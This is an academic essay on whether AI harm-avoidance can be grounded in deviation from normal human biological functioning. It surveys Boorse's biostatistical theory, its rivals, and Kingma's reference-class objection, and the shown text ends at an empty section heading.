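# Can harm be specified for AI as departure from normal human functioning?

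## What is the proposal, and why does it appeal to people designing AI?

Developers commonly instruct AI systems to avoid harming people, and such an instruction presupposes some account of what harm is. One candidate comes from biology and the philosophy of medicine. Hearts pump blood, lungs exchange gases, memory stores and retrieves information, and each seems to have a level of performance that is standard for human beings. A part or process of the body or mind functions normally when it reaches that level and is dysfunctional when it does not. On the proposal, an event harms a person when it makes some part of their body or mind work less well than is normal for human beings. Normal functioning is thus the baseline with which an AI system compares a person's actual state to decide whether harm has occurred.

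Such an account is appealing because the instruction "do no harm" does not settle which effects an AI should avoid. Suppose a care robot has this among its instructions while helping an eighty-year-old man recover from a broken hip. The exercises that will get him walking again hurt, and the third whisky he wants could damage his liver. He has also grown fond of the robot and may grieve when its lease ends in a month. A chatbot with the same instruction faces a similar problem when a user asks for blunt criticism of a novel that took her six years to write.

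Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, that a robot may not injure a human being, has the same gap. Penn Today reports that engineers at the University of Pennsylvania think AI-enabled robots still fall dangerously short of that principle, though they see substantial progress on chatbots. Part of the trouble is that a robot perceives the world so differently from a person that nobody can simply give it the concept of harm, as Salge and Polani (2017) point out in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*. They add that even lawyers, who share a language, argue in court over what harm is.

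### A catalogue without a rule of admission

*Designing robots that do no harm* (Hutler, Rieder and colleagues, 2023) examines what the instruction would require of healthcare robots. It starts from nonmaleficence, the principle in medical ethics that an agent should not directly cause harm. This principle forbids killing one patient to save five, even if doing so would maximise total benefit. Hutler and colleagues argue that a nurse or surgeon may hand a task to a robot only with good reason to believe that the robot will not violate the professional's own obligations, so the robot's designers must build the principle in. They describe four challenges in doing this.

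The conceptual challenge is to specify which harms a robot is responsible for. An eldercare robot that cannot climb stairs is not responsible for preventing a fall on the second floor, but it may be responsible for phoning for help if it can detect the fall. A surgical robot that leaves a sponge in a wound has caused the infection that follows, even though leaving something behind looks like an omission.

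The technical challenge is to give the machine what Hutler and colleagues call a harm ontology, a structured catalogue of harms, hazards and vulnerabilities. In the version that one of them was developing, computer vision identifies the objects and people in a scene, and a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts) connects attributes of the objects to the vulnerabilities of particular people. Danger therefore depends on both the object and the person, so a wet floor is more dangerous to the man with the mending hip than to his grandson. Besides bodily harm, the planned catalogue covers financial, emotional and reputational harms, and even the loss of objects that a community values.

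A robot that can recognise damage still faces a moral challenge, because some damage is part of the job. A surgical incision injures tissue, but that is generally no reason to call off the operation, whereas a nicked artery is a harm the robot should have avoided. The political challenge is how to settle trade-offs, such as the one between facial recognition and privacy, which Hutler and colleagues would leave to democratic institutions.

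Their catalogue lacks a rule for deciding what goes into it. They judge that a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps someone's toe has inconvenienced the person without harming them, and that a floor-cleaning robot that knocks away a shopper's cane may do serious injury. Most readers will agree, but the verdicts rest on intuition. The incision is shakier. In one passage Hutler and colleagues treat it as a localised harm that the surgery justifies, and in another they want the robot to recognise that it is not a harm at all. A designer would need to know which. If the incision is a justified harm, the robot has a reason to keep it as small as possible; if it is no harm, that reason disappears. (In a follow-up, Jebari and Greenberg (2026), in *Machine Understanding of Harms*, draw material for such catalogues from verbs like "puncture" and "poison".)

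The wider literature on AI harms offers little help. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) finds no agreed list of harms in any field that uses the term. *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) reports that the overwhelming majority of articles on algorithmic harm never define it. Those that do usually borrow from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defines a harm as a setback to an interest, meaning anything in which a person has a stake. But people have stakes in many things, some of them odd, and people who have adapted to bad conditions may not notice a setback that is plain to everyone else. An engineer who adopts Feinberg's definition must therefore work out what a person's interests are, which is not obviously easier than working out what harms them.

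### Three claims

The appeal to normal functioning promises a way out of this. It bundles together three claims:

1. The biology claim: biology can say what normal human functioning is.
2. The harm claim: harm consists in being pushed below normal functioning.
3. The neutrality claim: the resulting target is value-neutral, meaning that facts alone fix it, so that people with different values would have to agree on it.

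Each of these claims can fail while the others hold. The biological facts might not settle how much grief is normal after a death, even if the question involves no value judgement. The harm claim could fail even if biologists could specify normal functioning for every organ and mental capacity, since a robot that leaks its patient's bank details harms him financially but leaves his organs working as before. Neutrality could fail even if biologists can specify what a normal hip does and harming the hip just means damaging it. Somebody still has to decide how much risk to the hip is worth a week with less pain, and a target that includes that decision is no longer neutral.

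Whether a baseline is neutral is also a separate question from whether it is useful. The legal limit on drivers' blood alcohol reflects a judgement about acceptable risk, yet police officers routinely apply it without trouble. A neutral baseline could still be useless to a robot that can't measure it.

The proposal is attractive because people who disagree about religion, ambition and sex mostly agree that a broken femur is bad for whoever has it. Instruments can also measure signs of functioning, such as walking speed or blood oxygen, and engineers want something measurable. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017), Christoph Salge complained that Asimov's laws depend on language, which has "a high degree of ambiguity", and wanted a substitute that a machine could compute.

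The proposal also has some philosophical support. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin holds that a harm is a condition that clashes severely with a person's will. She treats the "interruption of life function" as harm only in an extended sense, the one we use when we speak of harming plants and insects. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, replies that interrupting a life function is a paradigm of harm for people as well. If someone breaks your arm while you are unconscious and then restores it to its original state, the break harmed you even though your will was not involved. A standard based on functioning correctly counts the break as harm without asking the victim anything, which would be useful for a care robot whose patients may be sedated or have dementia. Rabenberg's argument is directed at Shiffrin's theory, though, and does not extend to defining harm biologically. It shows that loss of function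 is a clear case of harm, which is much weaker than the harm claim.

### Who comes near the proposal

Several people writing about AI have looked for a factual anchor of roughly this kind. Salge and Polani's substitute for "do no harm" is empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's possible actions can affect what it will later perceive. For a single time step,

$$E(r) = \max_{p(a)} I(A_t;\, S_{t+1} \mid r)$$

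where $r$ is the present state of the world, $A_t$ is the agent's action, $S_{t+1}$ is what its senses register next, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one of them reveals about the other. The maximum runs over all the ways in which the agent might choose its actions. To protect a person, the robot computes this quantity for the person's actions and senses and then behaves so as to keep it high. In one of Salge and Polani's simulations a laser beam bars a human's way but cannot hurt the robot. The robot's best positions turn out to be those where its body blocks the beam, and only when the human is close enough to walk through. Nobody has to program a penalty for death, because a dead agent has no empowerment.

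This comes close to protecting functioning, but the formula does not refer to what is normal for human beings. A locked door can lower empowerment just as a broken leg can. The robot also tries to maximize empowerment, whereas the normal-function proposal only sets a minimum level of functioning. Salge and Polani do not offer empowerment as a complete ethics, and they concede that it suits short time horizons best. It can therefore miss slow harms such as smoking, since one cigarette hardly changes what a person can do in the next minute.

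The forum post *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* defines the "human values" that an AI system would try to learn as the evolved adaptations that give humans their preferences about outcomes. This is a purely descriptive definition of values, not of harm, and it ranks outcomes only partially. It gives a clear answer about killing everyone, but a vague answer or none to many other questions. It differs most from a standard of normal functioning when evolved tastes no longer suit people's surroundings. Humans evolved to love sugar and fat, and many now get diabetes and heart disease as a result. A standard of normal functioning would put a healthy heart ahead of satisfying those tastes. The post finds no way to settle such conflicts in evolutionary psychology and falls back on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

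An evolutionary origin also doesn't automatically give a value authority. Some arguments use the origins of our values to challenge them, and *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines what those arguments imply for AI. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala also looks to science for a definition, identifying human values with mental representations that encode the brain's value function (in reinforcement learning, an estimate of how good a situation is). This too is a theory of what people value, and people can value things that damage their livers.

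The writer closest in spirit to this proposal is hagen b, who argued in a forum post against aligning AI with human preferences because people often prefer what is bad for them. For hagen b, health, social bonds and meaningful work are "facts about the kind of being a human is", which biology, psychology and other sciences can discover. On this view, a heart that fails to circulate blood is defective, not merely different. This sounds much like the biology claim, but hagen b's target is flourishing, which includes far more than working organs and which hagen b calls normative from the start. A greater difficulty for engineers is that hagen b denies that studying these facts will produce a specification anyone could align a machine to.

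None of these writers asserts all three claims, so the full proposal is a composite. Its parts have to be judged by arguments made elsewhere, mostly in a long dispute about disease.

### Naturalists and normativists

Naturalists in that dispute think that biology can settle what is a dysfunction without any value judgement. The most influential of them is Christopher Boorse, whose biostatistical theory equates health with statistically normal functional ability. Normativists think that calling a condition a dysfunction or a disease already depends on value judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* discusses a closely related view, constructivism. Naturalists can concede that our interests might decide which dysfunctions we call diseases, just as gardeners' interests decide which plants count as weeds but not what the plants' biology is. Normativists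 deny that there is a value-free list of dysfunctions to choose from.

Both positions raise problems for the proposal. Naturalists support the biology claim, but they typically add that some departures from normal functioning are harmless or even beneficial, and many accept that judging a dysfunction to be bad for someone depends on values. So the harm claim does not follow from naturalism alone. If the constructivists are right, the problem is worse, because on their view we first judge that a condition harms people and then label the biological process behind it abnormal. An AI developer's definition of harm as dysfunction would then be circular.

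Normativists can also explain the agreement about broken bones, and it is this agreement that makes the proposal attractive. In a summary of the debate quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Philip Kitcher notes that, on the constructivist view, people sometimes agree about a disease only because they all accept the same values. They would agree about a broken leg, for example, because everyone wants to walk. Such agreement would not be evidence that biology had settled anything, and it would end once people's values diverged.

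Homosexuality is the standard historical case. Until the 1970s, the dominant view in psychiatry was that it was a mental illness, and an AI system built on the medical opinion of 1965 would have treated it as a defect. Activists got the classification changed with moral arguments, without any new discovery, which normativists take as a sign that it had always depended on values. Naturalists reply that psychiatrists had failed to follow their own scientific principles. Even if the naturalists are right, a developer has to rely on the experts of the day for a list of dysfunctions, and the list in 1965 was wrong.

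### Four tests

The philosopher Ben Bradley has proposed criteria for any theory of harm, and Rabenberg adopts most of them. Two apply directly to a standard for machines. The standard should pick out the right cases, counting the nicked artery, the broken arm and the leaked bank details as harms, but not the bumped toe. It should also avoid contested values. Bradley asks only that a theory of harm not presuppose a particular theory of well-being. The neutrality claim, that facts alone fix the target, is stronger.

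Engineers also need definite answers. Two teams with the same data on the man with the hip ought to reach the same verdict, so someone has to specify whom "normal" describes and how far below normal counts as harm.

The standard should also stay fixed when an AI system acts on it. Philosophers who argue over single cases of arm-breaking have had little reason to worry about this, because breaking one arm does not change what arms normally do. But a system with hundreds of millions of users could change what is normal. If ten years of relying on it left most of them with poorer memories, a norm computed from the current population would fall too, and almost nobody would count as harmed.

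## How do naturalistic theories define normal function?

Boorse's biostatistical theory offers something close to a norm computed from the current population. On this theory, a part of the body is pathological when it does its job much worse than the same part does in similar people. In *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, Boorse (1977) wanted to explain what doctors mean by "disease" when they say that health is the absence of disease. In that sense the word covers broken bones, birth defects and gunshot wounds as well as malaria, so he later switched to "pathological".

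### Boorse's theory, step by step

Boorse's theory defines function in terms of goals. He calls organisms goal-directed because they adjust to changes in their surroundings in ways that keep leading to the same result, and this behavior requires no conscious purpose. The goals form a hierarchy. A spider's cells make certain compounds, the compounds let its muscles contract, the contractions let it spin a web, and the web helps it survive and reproduce. A part's function is what it contributes to the goals at the top. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping is its function because the sound doesn't help keep the animal alive.

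Biology does not fully settle which goals functions ultimately serve. Boorse admits that the same behaviour often serves the individual's survival, the survival of the species and the spread of its genes at the same time, and that geneticists and ecologists may care about different ones of these. He picks individual survival and reproduction because physiology textbooks seem to. Once the goals are fixed, he argues, whether a kidney contributes to them is an empirical question. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that every statement about function is a value judgement. But the choice of goals still depends on the interests of physiologists, and an AI developer who uses the theory adopts that choice.

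A contribution counts as a function only if it is typical of a group, which Boorse calls the reference class. If a squirrel catches its tail in a crack and so fails to run under a car, that single lucky event does not make defence against cars a function of squirrel tails. A whole species is too broad a reference class, since the organs of men and women, or of infants and adults, do partly different things. Boorse therefore uses an age group of one sex, such as girls of seven to nine, though critics dispute whether he is justified in dividing the species this way.

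His definition has four clauses:

1. The reference class is "a natural class of organisms of uniform functional design", namely the members of one species who share a sex and an age group.
2. What a part or process normally does, its function, is a "statistically typical contribution" that it makes, in members of that class, to their own survival and reproduction.
3. A member of the class is healthy when every internal part is ready to perform all its normal functions, whenever the usual occasion arises, "with at least typical efficiency".
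4. Any kind of internal state that pushes at least one of these abilities below the typical level is a disease.

The third clause refers to readiness because a part can be faulty even if it never has to work. A haemophiliac who is never injured still has a disease, since his blood would not clot if he were. "Efficiency" means how well a part serves the goals, not how active it is, so a thyroid gland that makes too much hormone is as inefficient as one that makes too little. Only a shortfall in efficiency counts as disease, so a long-distance runner's unusual heart is healthy.

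In symbols, which Boorse does not use, the test is

$$e_F(x) < \bar{e}_F(R) - d$$

where $e_F(x)$ is the efficiency with which part $x$ performs function $F$, $\bar{e}_F(R)$ is the mean efficiency in the reference class $R$, and $d$ is a margin greater than zero. The part is pathological when the inequality holds. Boorse says that the margin "can only be conventionally chosen", and he thinks this rarely matters, because most diseases cause deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard. (He also suggests a second route to pathology, for limits on function that the environment causes directly. Lungs that polluted air has irritated would then count as diseased even if everybody had them.)

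### A worked example

Suppose the man with the mending hip needs a painkiller that can harm the kidneys, and his robot has to work out whether his kidneys are normal for a man of eighty. The function that matters here is removing waste from the blood. A common proxy for how well the kidneys do this is the filtration rate, the volume of fluid they filter from the blood each minute. The figures below are invented.

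| Input | Value in the example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Part and function | Kidneys, removing waste | Physiology |
| Indicator of efficiency | Filtration rate | Physiology |
| The man's own level | 50 ml per minute, at rest and after drinking normally | A laboratory test |
| Reference class | Men aged 75 to 84 | A decision about how to group people |
| Typical level in the class | Mean of 65, standard deviation of 12 | A population survey |
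| Margin | 1.64 standard deviations, or about 20 | Convention |

The cutoff is 65 − 20 = 45. The man's 50 is above it, so his kidneys are normal. (If filtration rates follow a bell curve, this margin marks off the lowest 5 per cent of the class.)

If he is compared instead with men of thirty, whose mean might be 110 and standard deviation 15, the cutoff rises to about 85 and his kidneys fall far below it. If he is compared with men his own age but the margin is reduced to one standard deviation, the cutoff is 53 and his kidneys again fall below it. Two of the six inputs, the reference class and the margin, are chosen rather than discovered, and changing either can reverse the verdict in a borderline case. A man whose kidneys managed only 10 ml would fall below the cutoff on all three settings, and Boorse has this kind of case in mind when he plays down the margin.

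Even with a verdict, the robot does not yet know whether the painkiller is a good idea, because Boorse explicitly offers a theory of pathology, not of what is good for people. Cowpox is a disease, but it could save your life during a smallpox epidemic. Short-sightedness is a disease that might keep you out of the infantry. Being short is not a disease, but it may do more to spoil a person's life than a minor allergy. Calling something a disease also doesn't imply that anyone ought to treat it. Nearly half a century later, Boorse (2024), in *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, still defines the pathological as a part's "statistically subnormal" ability to function, compared with others of the same age, sex and species, and leaves harm out. So a developer who turns the inequality into a harm detector can't cite Boorse in support.

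### From readings to efficiency

The kidney example was slightly misleading because it treated a reading as if it were a measure of efficiency. Hausman (2014) argues in *Health and Functional Efficiency* that working out efficiency from readings is the most important part of the job. He returns to Boorse's example of the thyroid, which regulates the body's use of energy, mainly through two hormones called T3 and T4. Normal blood levels run from 0.8 to 1.8 micrograms per litre for T3 and from 46 to 120 for T4. Suppose Jack's levels are too high and Jill's are too low. To work out whose thyroid is less efficient, we have to know what these levels do to people, which no survey of hormone levels can show. Too much hormone causes problems such as diarrhoea and muscle weakness, and too little causes problems such as fatigue and fainting. The fault might not even lie in Jill's thyroid, since another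 gland, the pituitary, controls how much hormone it produces.

Hausman therefore defines efficiency by comparison. Take two sets of capacities that a part might have, $C$ and $C'$, within a system $S$ that has a goal $G$. Assume that everything else in the organism works adequately and that the environment is one in which the part matters. Then $C$ is more efficient than $C'$ if and only if

$$P(S \text{ achieves } G \mid C) > P(S \text{ achieves } G \mid C')$$

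A part is efficient only relative to a system and a goal, and the system need not be the whole organism. The blood vessels in a malignant tumour can be very efficient at feeding the tumour while they shorten the patient's life. For whole organisms, Hausman thinks that natural selection, not human evaluation, sets the goal, and that strictly speaking the goal is fitness, the passing on of genes. A prairie dog that gives a warning call endangers itself, but there is nothing wrong with it. This account settles the choice of goal, which Boorse left to the interests of physiologists. But it does little to help the designer of a care robot, who has no obvious reason to care about the patient's genetic fitness.

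Whether a condition is pathological also depends on the environment used for comparison. Hausman uses what he calls benchmark environments, which are widespread, stable and long-lasting, and in which the species has maintained its population. Without such a benchmark, scurvy would count as healthy in any place without vitamin C, because everybody there would have it.

Hausman reads Boorse as using statistics only to find the median level of efficiency, which natural selection more or less guarantees to be adequate as long as the environment is stable. On this reading, a part is pathological if it works much worse than the median part, however many people have parts that work just as badly. Hausman himself would rely on the median even less. If excellent functioning is readily attainable, as with teeth free of decay, he makes it the standard even where few people reach it. If a level of functioning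 seriously threatens the system's goals and better levels are within reach, he counts it as pathological no matter how common it is. He uses the median only for the cases in between.

He also thinks that the line between healthy and pathological matters less than comparisons of how healthy two conditions are. George can walk a couple of blocks before the pain in his hip stops him, while Peter can walk for miles but can't jog. Peter's hip is healthier, wherever the line falls. This is an advantage for a robot ordered to avoid harm, since it could recognise that a fall had left its patient's hip more like George's than Peter's without using a cutoff.

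But comparisons of this kind only rank hearts or hips. They don't say how much worse one is than another, as Thorell (2021), in *Pathology as Reduced Efficiency*, points out. They also require a time span: one woman's heart may give her the better chance of surviving the next year, and another's the better chance of surviving the next twenty. Thorell's solution is to imagine a standard organism for the person's reference class, give it the person's own part in place of its original one, and see what happens to its life expectancy:

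$$\text{efficiency}(x) = \frac{L(S_x)}{L(S)}$$

Here $L(S)$ is the number of years the standard organism can expect to live from now, and $L(S_x)$ is that number after the swap, without treatment. The standard is the best functioning that a significant share of the class could readily have had, which may be better than average. In Thorell's example, Curt is sixty and has acute myeloid leukaemia, so his bone marrow makes far too few blood cells. A standard man of sixty can expect to live another 20 years, but with Curt's marrow he could expect only about 0.2, so the marrow's efficiency is 0.2/20 = 0.01. A part is pathological if its efficiency is at or below some constant between 0 and 1, which again has to be set by convention.

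The score makes different organs comparable, but only in terms of survival. Thorell proposes a separate measure for reproduction. Many of the losses that patients would mind most, such as a paralysed thumb or a lost sense of smell, hardly shorten life, so their scores would stay close to 1.

### Functions that selection preserved

Boorse, Hausman and Thorell all define a part's function by what such parts do for organisms now. Rival philosophers define a trait's function by its history, as its selected effect, meaning the effect for which natural selection preserved it. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped our ancestors leave descendants, which is why we have hearts. According to *A domino theory of disease*, the relevant effects are those that raised the ancestors' inclusive fitness (roughly, their success in passing on genes, including through relatives) "in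 recent evolutionary history". A trait's function therefore depends on the selection that has recently maintained it, whatever first produced it.

Jerome Wakefield combines this idea of function with a judgement about harm. Wakefield (2014), in *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis, Part 1*, sets two conditions for a medical disorder:

- **Dysfunction:** some internal mechanism cannot perform its biological function, which for Wakefield is the one it was selected for. This is a matter of fact.
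- **Harm:** the dysfunction harms the individual. This is a value judgement.

Wakefield agrees with Boorse that there is no disorder without dysfunction, but he thinks the dysfunction must also be harmful. Boorse has replied that people who want a value-laden concept can start from his and add "evaluative criteria, to taste". Whichever of them better describes medicine, Wakefield's analysis is hard to reconcile with the idea that harm consists in dysfunction, because his harm condition would then add nothing to his dysfunction condition. He includes both because he thinks biology supplies only the dysfunction condition.

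The selected-effects account has its most interesting consequences in old age. *Evolution, dysfunction and disease* (Griffiths and Matthewson 2018) draws on life-history theory, the branch of evolutionary biology that treats an organism as a process running from birth to death. An organism's resources are limited, so those it uses to reproduce now are unavailable for growing or repairing its body. Natural selection favors different trade-offs at different ages, and so shapes a series of bodies, of which the young adult's is only one.

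Griffiths and Matthewson compare three ages in an East Asian population. Almost all two-year-olds can digest lactose, the sugar in milk, and none has osteoarthritis. Most twenty-year-olds can no longer digest lactose, and almost all eighty-year-olds have osteoarthritis. On Boorse's original theory neither condition is a disease, because each is typical for its age. Ordinary people in Western countries would call both diseases. Griffiths and Matthewson think only osteoarthritis is one. Mammals stop making the enzyme that digests lactose when they are weaned, because producing it any longer would waste resources, so losing it is part of normal development. But natural selection never favoured stiff, painful joints. They are a side effect, for instance of selection for some genes that help the young but damage the old, since the young have more of their reproduction ahead of them. An arthritic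 knee is therefore dysfunctional at eighty, even though it is typical at that age. If the man with the mending hip also has arthritic knees, his robot would have to classify them as normal under Boorse's theory and as dysfunctional under Griffiths and Matthewson's.

The account also makes dysfunction depend on ancestry. In northern Europe, selection favoured adults who could digest milk, so a northern European who can't has a dysfunction, while an East Asian with the same trouble does not. For people of mixed descent, Griffiths and Matthewson accept that the answer is objectively vague. They point out that a doctor may give everyone with symptoms the same advice, to avoid dairy products. That is sensible, but it suggests that the classification is of little use to the patient.

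Getting the evidence is harder still. It is clear enough that many bodily traits have been useful recently. Pale skin, for example, helps people in northern Europe make vitamin D in weak sunlight. But our ancestors lived in small populations, where chance can outweigh selection. Griffiths and Matthewson (2020) defended their view against a critic in *Diseases are Not Adaptations and Neither are Their Causes*. Griffiths has since argued, with Christie, Brusse and colleagues in *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?*, that selected effects explain why we have a trait only under restrictive assumptions, such as a selective environment that stays uniform and unchanging.

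### Causal roles and idealisations

The philosopher Robert Cummins defined a component's function as whatever it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it, with no reference to history or survival. This fits much of what medical researchers do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists who have looked at biomedicine think we can understand an organ's function without treating the organ as an adaptation. Kenneth Schaffner goes further and argues that talk of what an organ is for only guides research, and that physiologists can drop it once they know the mechanism.

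The difficulty is that a researcher can analyse any of a system's many capacities. Jared Diamond, for example, analysed plants and animals by what they contributed to colonial expansion. It is also unclear how a part could ever malfunction, since even a failing heart contributes to the body's capacity to die. Peter Godfrey-Smith answers that a heart malfunctions when it can't play the role that other hearts play in explaining how the larger system works. Paul Davies objects that if pumping is what makes something a heart, then something that can't pump isn't a heart at all, so it can't be a malfunctioning one. But pathologists recognise hearts in corpses, where nothing pumps, by their position and their connections to other organs. Godfrey-Smith's view therefore seems stronger, but it relies on a comparison with other hearts, which brings back the question of which hearts to compare.

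A standard for normal function can also come from theory rather than from comparison with other people's organs. Wachbroit (1994), in *Normality as a biological concept*, argues that biologists have a notion of normality that is neither statistical nor evaluative. The normal heart in a physiology textbook is an idealised heart that nothing has disturbed, and perhaps no actual heart matches it. Wachbroit compares its role to that of ideal entities in physics.

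Boorse also says that there may be no perfect frog. But he derives his ideal frog by averaging over a large sample, so if most frogs were ill for long enough, his ideal would change. Wachbroit's would not, because it describes how a frog works when nothing interferes. The drawback of Wachbroit's approach is that an idealisation doesn't include a limit on acceptable deviation. A robot couldn't work out from the textbook heart alone how far a patient's heart can differ from it before something is wrong. Someone also has to decide whether eighty-year-olds' hearts should be compared with a separate ideal.

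### A case that divides the accounts

Reading is probably too recent for natural selection to have shaped it, and seems to be a by-product of older abilities. The philosopher Elselijn Kingma has used reading to object to the selected-effects account. A child could be unable to learn to read despite good teaching, even though every ability that evolution selected works normally.

| Account | Data a machine would need | Does the child have a dysfunction? |
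|---|---|---|
| Biostatistical theory | How efficiently the part works in the child and in others of the same sex and age, and a margin | Yes, if reading typically helps such children to survive or reproduce |
| Functional efficiency | How different levels of performance change the chance of reaching a stated goal in a benchmark environment | Only if literate societies are old and stable enough to serve as a benchmark |
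| Selected effects | The recent selective history of the trait in the child's lineage (and, for a disorder in Wakefield's sense, a judgement about harm) | No |
| Causal role | A causal model of the system, and a choice of which capacity to explain | Yes, if the capacity is reading |
| Idealisation | A model of the undisturbed human being, and a tolerance | Only if the model includes reading |

Wakefield, like Griffiths and Matthewson, would deny that a child can be unable to read while all her older abilities work normally. On their view, there must be a fault in one of those abilities, such as her vision or her grasp of symbols. That may well be true of most real cases. But a machine that reasoned this way would be inferring a dysfunction from the child's inability to read, when the selected-effects account was supposed to let it identify dysfunction independently.

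Hospitals already collect much of the data in the first row of the table, but nobody has a record of recent selection for most human traits. A machine that relied on selected effects would therefore often have to guess a trait's history from how common the trait is and how useful it looks today, which are the facts Boorse uses.

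## Can the comparison group and the cutoff be chosen without values?

Of these accounts, Boorse's comes closest to one a hospital computer could apply. But somebody has to choose its reference class and its margin, and in the kidney example either choice could reverse the verdict. Boorse nonetheless holds that recognising disease is "a matter of natural science, not evaluative decision". If he is right, the facts must settle both choices.

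### Which groups count?

The best-known attack on this view is six pages long. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, accepts most of Boorse's definitions and asks where the reference classes come from. Boorse can't do without them. A woman whose testosterone is at a level normal for men generally counts as ill, and a standard for the whole species would miss this. But he can't allow every group to be a reference class either. If uncommonly heavy drinkers had a class of their own, their damaged livers would be typical of it, and the theory would call them healthy. The argument runs as follows:

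1. On Boorse's theory, a person's health depends on the reference class, and different classes give different verdicts.
2. The theory is therefore correct only if it uses appropriate classes. Women are an appropriate class, and heavy drinkers and short-sighted people are not.
3. Boorse can't exclude the unwanted classes on the ground that their members are ill, because the theory is supposed to tell us who is ill.
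4. No other empirical fact separates the appropriate classes from the rest.
5. So the choice of classes is evaluative, and the line between health and disease is too.

Most of the paper defends the fourth step by examining Boorse's phrase "a natural class of organisms of uniform functional design". "Natural" might mean occurring in nature, but diseases occur in nature too. It might mean common, but short-sightedness is common, and queen bees are rare yet should certainly have a class. It might refer to natural kinds, groupings that exist independently of whether anyone recognises them. Boorse would then have to show that men form a natural kind and people with Down's syndrome do not, although in both cases a genetic structure produces recognisable features. Uniformity doesn't help, since genetic syndromes also make people resemble one another. "Design" can't just mean what is in the genes,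 because Huntington's disease is in the genes as much as maleness is. If it means whatever natural selection maintains, Boorse needs a way to exclude sickle-cell anaemia, which selection also maintains.

Kingma then imagines a rival theory, the XST, which is identical to Boorse's except that it also divides people by sexual orientation. In Boorse's theory, the comparison group for gay men is all men, and homosexuality counts as a disease because it interferes with typical reproduction. Boorse accepts this classification but denies that it makes homosexuality bad or means that anyone should treat it. In the XST, the comparison group is other gay men, so homosexuality is not a disease. Whether homosexuality is a disease therefore depends on which theory is correct, and examining people's bodies would not settle that.

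The fifth step does not follow from the fourth. When the facts leave a choice open, people may settle it by their values, by convention, or by preferring the simpler theory. Several of the replies rely on this point.

### The replies

Kingma expected Boorse to say that choosing wood over concrete for a house is evaluative, but that this doesn't make the concept of wood evaluative. She accepts the point and thinks it leaves him with the more modest claim that his theory is value-free once somebody has fixed the reference classes.

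Boorse wanted more than that. Werkhoven (2020) recounts in *Health and Reference Classes* that in 2014 Boorse compared choosing between the two theories to choosing whether to define "mare" as an adult female horse or as an adult female mammal. The first definition is correct, and we can see this without relying on values by checking how people use the word. We can check how doctors use "disease" in the same way. Werkhoven doubts that this would persuade a critic, who can answer that doctors' usage reflects their values.

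Werkhoven offers three better replies, one of them to the charge of circularity in step 3. A definition is circular if you must already understand the word to understand the definition. But you can understand "statistically normal functioning within a reference class" without knowing who is ill. Boorse may then use known cases of illness to justify his choice of classes, just as a philosopher tests a theory of causation against clear cases of cause and effect. This seems to answer the objection to the definition, but it helps less if you are an engineer who wants to use the theory to find out who is ill. If Boorse picked the classes to match verdicts that doctors already held, a machine that uses them will repeat those verdicts in exactly the cases where people dispute them.

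Another reply is that values didn't sort the healthy from the ill in the first place. Sterility is a pathology even when it is welcome, as it could be to someone with a large family and no contraception. People dislike being ugly, but ugliness is not a disease. Werkhoven concludes that pathological conditions have something else in common, and that age, sex and species are the right divisions because they capture it. The examples count against the crude view that a disease is whatever somebody dislikes, but normativists have more careful views. According to *Wherein is the concept of disease normative?* (Amoretti and Lalumera 2021), Lawrie Reznek requires a disease to harm standard members of the species in standard circumstances, and to need medical intervention. Sterility would presumably meet these requirements and ugliness would not, so the examples don't count against Reznek.

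Werkhoven's remaining reply points to the gap between steps 4 and 5. Philosophers choose between theories for reasons such as simplicity and fit with clear cases. Boorse's theory is simpler than its rivals, and a theory with a separate class for heavy drinkers wrongly counts their diseased livers as healthy. This is a good answer to the example of the drinkers, although a normativist could attribute agreement about their livers to shared values too. As Werkhoven admits, the reply doesn't help with contested cases, because the two theories then disagree only about the condition in dispute.

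For those cases Werkhoven proposes a rule. If it makes sense to ask whether a condition is a pathology, we have to compare people who have it with people who don't, so the condition can't define a reference class. It makes no sense to ask whether being a parrot or a woman is healthy, so species and sex can stay as reference classes. But people disagree about which questions make sense. Psychiatrists in 1965 thought it sensible to ask whether homosexuality is a pathology. Many people now find that question as odd as the one about being a woman, and if they are right, the rule no longer excludes the XST. Werkhoven also concedes that in a sense we can ask whether being a certain age is healthy. If that is enough to exclude age as a reference class, the man with the mending hip has to be compared with younger men too, and his kidneys may well count as abnormal.

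In *A note on being healthy*, Wiśniewski disputes step 4 by proposing that a natural class qualifies as a reference class only if the features its members share don't reduce their prospects of survival and reproduction below the species average. This test excludes heavy drinkers without appealing to values. But Kingma (2012), in a reply with the same title, answered that men die at higher rates than women at every age, and being male is not a disease. Newborns are also a problem for the test. Kingma points out that Boorse introduced reference classes because some healthy groups have worse prospects than others, so a test that requires at least average prospects would exclude groups he needs.

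Two other papers defend Boorse. In one of them, *A naturalist response to Kingma's critique of naturalist accounts of disease*, Hershenov (2020) argues that naturalists can justify both their reference classes and their choice of survival and reproduction as goals without circularity, arbitrariness or value judgements. However, Boorse and Hausman disagree about the goals, so a developer would still have to choose which to use, though the disagreement doesn't prove that values are involved.

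*On the Limits of Kingma's Critique of Boorse's Bio-Statistical Theory* accuses Kingma of a "decomposition fallacy" in her argument about uniformity. She does test the words of Boorse's phrase one at a time, and a phrase can pick out something that none of its words picks out alone. But even read as a whole, the phrase doesn't obviously exclude people with Down's syndrome. Perhaps they are uniform in some ways without sharing a functional design, but Boorse's functions are relative to a reference class, so we can't work out the functional design until we have picked a class. Taken as a class, people with Down's syndrome also have typical ways of functioning.

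### Carol's gut

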